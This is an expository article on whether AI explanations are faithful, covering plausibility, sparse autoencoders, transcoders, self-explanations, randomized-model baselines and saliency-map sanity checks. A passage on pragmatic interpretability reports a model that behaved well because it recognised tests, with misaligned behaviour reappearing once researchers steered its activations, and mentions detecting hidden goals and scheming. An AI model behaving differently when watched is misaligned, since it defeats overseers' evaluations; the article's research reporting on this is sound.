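# Can an Explanation Be Stable, Sparse and Convincing yet Unfaithful?

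## Faithfulness and the three properties used in its place

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, billions of them in a large language model. Training sets the numbers used in these operations, and no programmer chooses them individually, so the people who build a network cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. An explanation is meant to give the reason in a form people can understand, such as a marked-up picture, a list of influential words or a paragraph of prose. The law requires some explanations. Lenders in the United States must give an applicant the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the regulation and the purpose of the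 law behind it call for reasons that match the real basis of the model's decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, and much later work follows them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a second program, trained on justifications that people wrote, which writes a justification for each of the model's decisions. The program learns to produce reasons that sound like a person's, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to how the first model works. They think the worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend, and believes it.

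An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, or the reverse. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights (the numbers set during training) is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. A researcher could also ask people which features they would use to make the prediction, then present their answers as an explanation of the model. Readers would find it entirely convincing, but it would have no connection to the model. Faithfulness also requires more than matching the model's outputs. Lyu and colleagues note that, given the same input, different sorting algorithms return the same list but take different steps to get there, so an accurate description of one is a false description of another.

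In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation does not match the model. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### Why there is no answer key

An engineer can score a network that recognises birds against labels from people who know birds, but no comparable labels exist for explanations of a large model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare against.

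Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes, but researchers lack a correct translation of those numbers into terms a person can use, or even an assurance that a given decision has one. They therefore use proxies, measurable properties that stand in for one they cannot measure directly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes existing assessments of faithfulness as proxies and warns that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

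Plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, is the most tempting substitute for faithfulness. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where XAI stands for explainable AI, cites a review of 312 papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. A common way to compute it is to measure the overlap between the features an explanation highlights and those that people marked as important. Low overlap is ambiguous, though. Lyu and colleagues imagine a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, and an explanation that highlights "the" and "a" instead of "awesome". The model may rely on those words because of a quirk in its training data, or the explanation may be wrong. Readers can't tell which is true from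 their sense of what a sensible model would do.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model decided.

Tests that change the model's input and measure its output come closer to measuring faithfulness. In a comprehensiveness test, the tester deletes the words that an explanation marks as important, and the model's confidence should fall. In a sufficiency test, the tester keeps only those words, and confidence should stay about the same. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive whenever it contains "great" or "superb", and one review contains both. An explanation that marks only "great" does perfectly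 on sufficiency but fails comprehensiveness outright, because the classifier still finds "superb" after "great" is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of three tests, these two and one that compares predicted with observed changes in the output, can reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. Choosing a test therefore partly means choosing what a reader should learn from the explanation.

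### The explanations in question

A *saliency map* is a picture that marks which parts of an input mattered most to a model's output. For a photograph, it is usually a heat map over the pixels. One common method computes, for each pixel, how much the predicted class's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Another covers parts of the image and records how far the score drops.

*Attention weights* come from inside the model. Most language models are transformers, in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions. The attention weights are the shares, summing to one, in which it mixes that information. Lyu and colleagues question whether these weights have a causal meaning, so a weight of 0.6 on "awesome" may not mean, as it seems to, that the word supplied most of the reason for the verdict.

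A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, works on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer and position while it processes an input. Single entries of that vector often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rebuild the whole vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where the function σ leaves most entries at zero. A decoder then adds up dictionary directions in proportion to the entries that survive, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make this loss small:

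L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. S is often the sum of the absolute values in f(x), so every nonzero entry increases the loss. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, which many papers call a feature. It has a fixed direction and an activation level that changes from input to input. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, so its designer picks the sparsity in advance. Both versions are trained to rebuild the activation accurately from few latents, and neither loss includes a term for what the model's later layers do with the activation.

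*Transcoders* address part of that gap. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes them as wide, sparsely active networks that imitate a model's MLP, the block within each transformer layer that processes every position separately. An SAE, by contrast, only reconstructs the model's activations at one point. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the technique to models of cell biology, gives the loss as ‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the target MLP(x) is the block's output for the input x, and z is the vector of latent activations. The practical advantage of transcoders is that they make it easier to analyze how a latent connects to one in a later layer. With SAEs, a researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames helps activate a later latent on one particular sentence, but still not know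 whether the link holds in general. With transcoders, the contribution is the product of how active the earlier latent is on this input and a connection strength that stays the same for all inputs. Researchers can then use the fixed strengths to identify a *circuit*, a small network of interacting latents.

A *self-explanation* is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. It may come after the answer, or before it as a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many language models write before answering. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a self-explanation is faithful. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts what the model will answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate.

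### Sparsity, cross-seed consistency and legibility

An explanation is sparse if it uses few elements, such as highlighted words, active latents or connections in a circuit. Lyu and colleagues call this minimality, list it among the principles of good explanation, and compare it to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest adequate theory. The usual measure for SAEs is L0, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as the mean number of active latents per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) train TopK SAEs that have 16,384 latents each and let 64 be active at a time, which gives an L0 of 64, or about 0.4 per cent of the dictionary.

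Cross-seed consistency is agreement between explanations from training runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that fixes a run's random starting values. Two SAEs may learn the same latents but store them in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, first pair up the latents of two runs to maximize total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They do the pairing once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's. They count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, each time with a similarity of at least 0.7, and the consistency score is the fraction of latents that are shared. Song and colleagues instead report the average similarity over all matched pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues score each latent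 separately, by the fraction of 95 other runs that contain a close match.

Legibility is how easily a person, or a language model standing in for one, can read an explanation and put it into words. The usual measure for latents is an auto-interpretability score, which reflects how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written label. Paulo and Belrose test each label on 100 passages where the latent is active and 100 where it is not, and score it from 0 to 1. Legibility overlaps with plausibility, but an explanation such as "The model decided on the basis of the second comma" is perfectly legible, and few readers would find it convincing.

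Researchers also use "stability" for two properties unrelated to seeds. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that some researchers use "stability", or even "fidelity", for what others call "robustness". Elsewhere, "fidelity" is a synonym for faithfulness.

An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure this by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input shifts by at most r. Max-sensitivity is the maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r, where Φ(x) is the explanation for the input x. Lower values are better. An explainer is repeatable if it gives similar explanations when run again on the same input. Some explainers draw random samples on each run, so *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*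 (2025) runs an explainer ten times on one example and averages the correlations between the results.

An explanation method can easily be stable in one of these three senses but not in another. A trained SAE is fully repeatable, since the same activation always switches on the same latents, but a second SAE trained from another seed may divide the activation up differently. A gradient-based saliency map is also repeatable, but an invisible change to the image can rearrange it. Robustness can also conflict with faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues observe that if a model's behaviour shifts abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation may have to shift with it.

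### An explainer that ignores the model

An "explainer" for a network that names the bird in a photograph could work without using the network at all. It could run an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that finds sharp transitions between light and dark, and mark the three sharpest edges in the picture. For a heron, it might mark the beak, a leg and the rim of a wing.

This output is sparse, with only three marks. The method uses no random starting values, so every run gives the same result. Anyone can read the output and put it into words, and many people would believe it, since a beak is a sensible thing to recognise a heron by. But the method would mark the same three edges if someone replaced the bird network with one that guesses the time of day. An explanation can therefore be stable, sparse and convincing yet contain no information about the model. If the network does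 rely on the beak, the marks are correct by coincidence.

The example is fairly realistic. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared edge detectors with real saliency methods and found that some of the images were strikingly similar, even though an edge detector uses neither a model nor training data. Each property can also be maximized by a trivial explanation. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, which returns the same map for every input, has the best possible max-sensitivity. Similarly, a blank map has the greatest possible sparsity.

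These cases show only that an explanation can have these properties without being faithful, not how often that happens among the explanations researchers actually produce. There are reasons to expect some connection. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should generally be faithful, because without robustness several conflicting explanations of the same behaviour can coexist. Experiments by Yeh and colleagues support a modest version of this claim. When they smoothed saliency maps by averaging over nearby inputs, sensitivity fell and fidelity, by their own measure, rose in most cases. It is therefore more useful to ask how much evidence of faithfulness each property gives.

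### How much a passed test is worth

The strength of a pass as evidence of faithfulness depends on how often faithful explanations pass the test and how often unfaithful ones do. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful.

As an invented example, suppose 90 per cent of faithful explanations and 85 per cent of unfaithful ones are sparse enough to pass some threshold. Out of 1,000 explanations, half of them faithful, 450 faithful and 425 unfaithful ones pass. About 51 per cent of the explanations that pass are therefore faithful, so passing raises the chance of faithfulness from 50 per cent by little more than one percentage point, even though 90 per cent of faithful explanations pass. A failure is more informative in this example, because 50 faithful and 75 unfaithful explanations fail,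 which lowers the chance of faithfulness to 40 per cent.

Adding tests helps only if they catch different failures. Lyu and colleagues write that passing more tests justifies more confidence in an explanation method, referring to tests of necessary conditions for faithfulness, such as whether an explanation changes when the model does. Passing all three tests of sparsity, consistency and legibility may justify almost no more confidence than passing one. The table compares the weak test above with a much stronger one, again using invented pass rates and even starting odds. "Independent" means that, within the faithful group and within the unfaithful group, passing one test makes passing the next no more likely. "Overlapping" means that the same explanations pass all three tests.

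| Faithful that pass | Unfaithful that pass | Chance of faithfulness after one pass | After three independent passes | After three overlapping passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 51% | 54% | 51% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 96% | 75% |

When the tests overlap fully, the second and third add nothing, however good each looks alone. If the same 85 per cent of unfaithful explanations pass all three weak tests, while faithful ones pass or fail each test independently, only 73 per cent of the faithful ones pass all three. Passing all three then lowers the chance that an explanation is faithful to about 46 per cent.

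These three properties probably overlap somewhat. The edge marker passes every test because it ignores the model and applies a simple fixed rule, and such rules tend to give output that is short, repeatable and easy to describe. The size of the overlap among real explanations has to be measured, as do the rates at which faithful and unfaithful explanations pass. A paper that reports only how well its explanations score supplies neither rate, because the scores do not show which explanations are faithful. The rate for unfaithful explanations is easier to estimate, because researchers can run the same method where there is nothing learned to find, such as on a network with random weights, and count how many of the results still look sparse, stable and readable.

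## Three views on what sparsity, stability and legibility show

In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation of a fact, which is the one most probably true, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. That opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power" is almost certainly true but explains next to nothing. A good conspiracy theory accounts for every detail but is almost certainly false. A complete printout of a model's weights is like the opium explanation in that it is true but gives little understanding. Sparsity and legibility make an explanation lovelier, whereas faithfulness is a kind of truth. Stability fits the distinction less neatly, because it describes how reliably a method gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is illuminating.

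Lipton thought that people rightly use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He also took seriously the question, which he named after Voltaire, of why lovelier explanations should be true more often. Interpretability researchers face the same question about neural networks. Some argue that sparse, simple and repeatable explanations of networks tend to be true. Others accept an explanation only after a test whose result would change if the model changed. Still others judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them, and think exact faithfulness is the wrong target for much of the work. Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification.

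### Sparse, simple and repeatable explanations as evidence of truth

The most exact argument concerns SAEs and begins with a conjecture about how networks store information. A layer whose activations have 1,000 dimensions can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model can use far more than 1,000 concepts. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, the network still represents each concept with its own direction, but the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does limited harm because few concepts are present in any one input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

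If the hypothesis is right, each activation has the form x = Aa, where the columns of A are the model's concept directions and a is a list of strengths, almost all zero. The output of an SAE's decoder has the same form, apart from a constant offset. An SAE might therefore find A, but it might also find another dictionary that rebuilds the activations equally well.

Sparsity can rule out the other dictionaries. If each point on a sheet of paper is a multiple of one of three fixed directions, the points fall on three lines through the origin. Plotting them reveals all three directions, even though the paper has only two dimensions. If each point instead mixes two of the directions, the points no longer fall on three lines. Any two directions span the whole sheet, so many other sets of three would account for the points just as well.

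Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. A list is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Their theorem needs A to meet the *spark condition*, under which two different k-sparse lists never produce the same activation:

A a₁ = A a₂ implies a₁ = a₂, for all k-sparse a₁ and a₂

This condition fails when two directions are active in a two-dimensional space, but almost every A satisfies it once the activations have at least 2k dimensions. If the condition holds and the data are varied enough, any dictionary B that rebuilds the same data exactly from k-sparse lists must be A with its columns reordered and rescaled, regardless of which algorithm found B.

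The proof works by counting. Activations built from a given set of k columns of A all lie in one k-dimensional subspace. B has only a limited number of sets of k columns, so with enough activations from that subspace, at least k of them must use the same set in B. Those k activations determine the subspace, so the k columns of B span it too. Every subspace spanned by k columns of A is therefore also spanned by k columns of B. Different subspaces share individual directions, and Hillar and Sommer use these overlaps to match the columns of A and B one by one.

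Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, which use k latents by design and are trained to push reconstruction error towards zero. For the spark condition, the researchers rely on a "round-trip property", which means that if the decoder turns a sparse list into an activation, the encoder should turn that activation back into the same list. Two lists could not then share an activation, because the encoder can return only one of them. If these conditions hold and the data are varied enough, two SAEs with different seeds must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale. The argument therefore links sparsity to cross-seed consistency, since runs should agree if sparse training has found the true directions.

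No real SAE meets all the theorem's conditions. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee needs at least k + 1 activations for every possible set of k directions, even when the data are drawn at random. With 16,384 directions and 64 active at a time, that is more than 10¹⁸² activations, while Song and colleagues train dictionaries of that size on 500 million tokens. Far fewer activations may be enough in practice, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The SAE's designer also has to choose a suitable dictionary size. Song and colleagues point out that an SAE with more latents than there are true features has "selection ambiguity", meaning that several latents match one feature about equally well and different runs pick different ones.

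A harder problem is that the theorem assumes the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what many people want an SAE to establish about a model's activations. The theorem gives no reason to think activations have this form. In practice, some reconstruction error always remains, and a large dictionary can approximate many kinds of data sparsely. The theorem also doesn't cover what later layers do with the directions, so an SAE could recover every direction correctly without showing which ones affect the output.

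#### Simplicity and description length

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a more general argument that doesn't depend on superposition. They start with two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations, each of which looked valid. Fit to the data was not enough to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore collect *explanatory virtues* from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that they take to be reliable signs of truth. These include simplicity, unification (explaining many observations together), fruitfulness (success on data nobody had when they formed the explanation) and being hard to vary, so that no small change to the explanation would give a better balance of fit and complexity.

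Counting also shows why simplicity might be a sign of truth. About a million different explanations can be written in exactly 20 bits. Suppose each has a one-in-two chance of matching any yes-or-no observation by luck. The chance that any of them matches 40 independent observations is then less than one in a million, so luck is a poor account of such a match. With 40 bits, there are about as many explanations as possible sets of observations, so a perfect match is little evidence of truth. Bayesians can also favor simpler explanations by giving an explanation of L bits a starting probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. The most probable explanation is then the one with the smallest *description length*, which is L plus the number of bits needed to specify the data given the explanation.

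This argument supports short descriptions, which are not always sparse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate *parsimony*, the number of entities in an explanation, from *conciseness*, its length in bits, and from *complexity*, the length of the shortest program that generates it. SAE sparsity is a form of parsimony, so it counts a simple entity and an intricate one equally. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity alone favours extremely wide dictionaries. For example, naming one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so naming 64 active latents takes 896 bits, leaving aside their activation levels. A dictionary of about a million latents might lower the L0 to 50, but each name would take 20 bits, which lengthens the description to 1,000 bits.

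Ayonrinde and Pearce tried their measure on images of handwritten digits. A dictionary that memorized whole digits could describe each training image with a single active latent, the sparsest possible description. But the best latents by description length represented line segments, which many digits share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this change of measure helps researchers choose a dictionary's width and avoid needless *feature splitting*, in which a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones.

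Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare explanations by their virtues only after checking that each one is about the model, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal chain and makes testable predictions. The edge detector that ignores the bird network would fail at the first step. They also concede that some SAE latents may barely affect the model's output. A researcher could adjust these free parameters without contradicting anything the model does, which makes the explanation easy to vary.

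#### Why repeatable findings might be real

Song and colleagues also value agreement between runs because a single run can produce latents that are accidents of its starting values. They argue that a latent which recurs across runs is more likely to be "a stable abstraction learned from the data distribution". Chance is a poor explanation for close matches. In a space of 768 dimensions, a typical width for a small language model, a latent's best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, whereas Song and colleagues report an average of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs.

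They give the same answer to researchers who consider SAE latents merely useful and to those who prefer to study whole circuits. People who steer a model with a latent, or delete one to remove a bias, assume that the latent is a definite thing. A circuit is also hard for anyone else to check if its latents change from run to run.

Agreement between runs shows that they have a common cause, but that cause need not be how the model computes. The runs also share an SAE design and a set of texts, which could also produce the agreement. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence about the model than it would be if the runs differed in both.

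*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that robust explanations should generally be faithful, but it also gives an example of the limits of repeatability. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male, and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine "el". In the example's training data, every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man, so "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit equally well. Both explanations are reproducible, but only the first suggests that the model infers gender from profession. To tell them apart, researchers need inputs on which they predict different things, such as a sentence about a male teacher. The paper therefore calls reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an explanation.

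### Tests whose results depend on the model

Some researchers would require explanations to pass a test of that kind first. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, and that evaluations of it should not use human ratings or labels. Human labels mislead most when the model is wrong. If a model classifies a glowing review as negative because of a stray comma, the faithful explanation looks absurd, and a tester who compares it with the words people highlighted will mark it down. Jacovi and Goldberg would also hold models to the same standard when their designers call them inherently interpretable, because they think that claim needs to be verified.

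A reader's rating and the number of highlighted words have the same weakness as the edge detector's marks, because neither would change if someone secretly replaced the model with another that gave the same output. An SAE's sparsity is a partial exception, because how accurately 64 latents can rebuild a model's activations depends on those activations. It may or may not depend on anything the model has learned.

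Tests that do involve the model rest on assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature, and they set them out without vouching for them:

- The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
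- The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

The sorting algorithms mentioned earlier are a counterexample to the model assumption. The prediction assumption is the basis for testing robustness. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one clear counterexample is enough to disprove it, while proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs.

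#### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If one random location in twenty passes the threshold, testing 1,000 random locations will produce about 50 false discoveries.

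Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a more persistent form of the same problem. They use "dead salmon" to describe a case where a complete analysis returns an explanation even though researchers know the system lacks the relevant mechanism. They propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which is inferred from limited data and may be wrong, and test it against explicit alternatives.

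The simplest alternative is a network with the same architecture and random weights. A researcher applies the method to the real network and records a score for the resulting explanation, then repeats the procedure on B randomized networks. If b of those score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomized networks matches the real score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. For narrower questions, a researcher can instead randomize one block of the network, rotate its activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy.

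The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Méloux and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, to detect whether film reviews were positive. On BERT, an early language model, the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But their results did not differ significantly at any layer from those of probes on randomized copies of BERT. Random networks still pass along information about which words are in the review, and that alone helps a probe.

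Méloux and colleagues regard this comparison as a low bar, and the larger part of their argument concerns explanations that clear it. They define an interpretability task by three choices: μ, a distribution of questions about the system, such as what it would output if someone fixed a certain activation; ℰ, the set of explanations a researcher will consider; and D, a measure of error. The quality of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

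L(e) = average over q drawn from μ of D(true answer to q, answer that e predicts)

The task is *identifiable* if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several incompatible explanations tie, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

In these terms, a preference for sparse or simple explanations is a restriction on ℰ, or a starting probability over it. Méloux and colleagues accept such preferences and agree that large and complex sets of explanations make false discoveries more likely, but they deny that simplicity always singles out one explanation. Suppose two components of a network each compute the answer, and either alone is enough. "The first component produces it" and "the second component produces it" are equally short, so a preference that treats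 the components alike gives no reason to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues call such redundancy *overdetermination* and expect it to be common in large networks. Earlier work has found many incompatible circuits that are both minimal and accurate. Stability doesn't help in this example, because an explainer that named the first component on every run would be stable even though its choice was arbitrary. Researchers would have to ask richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

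This reasoning also applies to claims that a network implements one particular algorithm. Méloux and colleagues allow that belief, but reply that anyone who wants to find the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. They call having such evidence identifiability.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that many tests which involve the model work badly on large language models. These models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single comparison proves little. Deleting a comma can change an answer, which makes it hard to say which inputs count as similar. A model may also still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed, because it relies on what it learned in training or on other cues. Repeated runs and better controls can answer part of this objection. In the last case, the test might even have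 succeeded. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation may be wrong. But the explanation may also have correctly identified one of two causes that are each enough to produce the answer, in which case the deletion test is misleading.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but in late 2025 it announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, comparing designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The researchers later found these numbers hard to interpret. Zero error would be ideal but is unrealistic, and it was unclear what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do. They report learning far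 more once they chose concrete tasks and checked whether SAEs helped.

The team calls these "proxy tasks", meaning objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal and give a clear result. Examples from Google DeepMind's summary of the post include uncovering a hidden goal in a model built to have one, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. These tasks are proxies for usefulness, not faithfulness.

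The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour fell unexpectedly to zero because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts that resembled a test and on prompts that resembled a real user's, then subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes that a crude method can matter a great deal even when researchers are far from fully understanding the model.

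This position answers the worry about false explanations well when explanations are easy to check. Nanda reports that SAEs do well when researchers don't know what they are looking for and want hypotheses, but lose to simpler methods when researchers already have a concept they want to detect or change. Someone searching for hypotheses benefits from latents that are few and easy to read. If half of them turn out to be misleading, follow-up tests will remove them, and the researcher loses some time. A companion post from Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise, and recommends goals that need no high-confidence explanation. Gathering evidence about why a model did one suspicious thing might be such a goal, whereas proving that a model is safe in every situation would need a high-confidence explanation.

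Even so, Nanda wants insights to be true as well as useful, and values objective tasks partly because researchers so easily fool themselves. The Claude experiment was an intervention, and its result depended on the model. Another aim in the companion post is to tell whether a model that introduced a security flaw was scheming or confused, and an explanation that merely sounded right would be dangerous there. Méloux and colleagues, who also call themselves pragmatists, agree that the right kind of explanation depends on a person's purpose. They add that a benchmark of usefulness, like any other, can produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") if nobody compares the result with a suitable baseline.

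Herrewijnen and colleagues extend the case for usefulness to self-explanations, which they describe as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly *actionable*, meaning able to help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to assess. For example, a language model could list the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records, so it matters little whether the same evidence influenced the model's output.

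The example works because the doctor wants to know about the patient. An engineer repairing the model, or a person contesting its decision, wants to know about the model itself, so for them an unfaithful account is worse than none. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose setting aside the idea that self-explanations are faithful accounts of reasoning, yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability complements faithfulness rather than replacing it. These statements are consistent only if the faithfulness required depends on the decision.

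Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it leaves out research whose uses can't be known in advance. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, likewise describes basic research on networks as a slow bet on benefits that nobody can specify beforehand. A more immediate difficulty is that success on a task can come from something other than a true explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, imagine a system that highlights nicer-looking words whenever the model is right.

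### What would have to be true for each view

Much of this disagreement depends on facts about networks and methods. The uniqueness argument works only if activations are, at least approximately, sparse sums of fixed directions. If they are, a sparse dictionary with very low error is serious evidence about the model's own concepts. But training will produce a sparse dictionary even if they aren't, and people may still find its latents easy to name.

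The argument from simplicity also assumes that training produces simple mechanisms. There are few short explanations, so one that fits a network's behaviour is unlikely to fit by luck. But the network's real mechanism may be long, redundant and full of exceptions, in which case a short explanation could predict most of the behaviour and still misdescribe how the network produces it.

Researchers can check both arguments directly by applying a method to randomized networks, which have learned nothing, and measuring how often it still finds sparse, stable and readable explanations. When explanations agree across seeds, the cause could be the model, the texts or the design of the explainer. Researchers can test each possible cause by changing it and holding the other two fixed.

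Those who judge explanations by their use care most about how well an explanation's usefulness carries over to new situations. An explanation that helps because it matches the model's computation should keep helping when the inputs change. The misleading highlights would stop helping once they no longer tracked the model's mistakes. Until then, a user could not tell the two kinds of explanation apart by looking at results on the original task.

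## Saliency maps that stay the same when the model is randomized

In 2018, researchers at Google Brain and Berkeley replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers and found that some popular saliency maps hardly changed. Their critics accept that a faithful explanation has to depend on the model, but dispute how much a map should change when the weights do and what else could keep it the same.

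### Computing three common maps

Let S be a network's score for one class, such as "heron", given the image x. The gradient map is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Software computes it by backpropagation, which starts at the score and works down through the layers using the chain rule. Many image networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input y unchanged and output zero otherwise. If R is the gradient that reaches a unit from the layer above, two methods send different amounts on to the layer below:

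- The gradient map sends R if y > 0, and otherwise 0.
- Guided Backpropagation sends R if y > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0.

The extra condition drops every unit whose activity would lower the heron score. The resulting map is no longer the derivative of the score, but it looks much better. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) describes the gradient map as very noisy and the Guided Backpropagation map as clean and easy to interpret.

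Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where each channel k holds a coarse grid of activations Aᵏ. It gives each channel a weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over the grid

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

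Adebayo and colleagues describe two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they gave new random weights to the top layers of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and redrew the saliency maps. They then repeated this on each block further down, in 17 steps, until no trained weights remained. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others unchanged, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

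The comparison of maps before and after randomization used rank correlation, which measures whether two maps order the pixels in the same way, both with and without the maps' plus and minus signs. For photographs, it also used two measures from image processing: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

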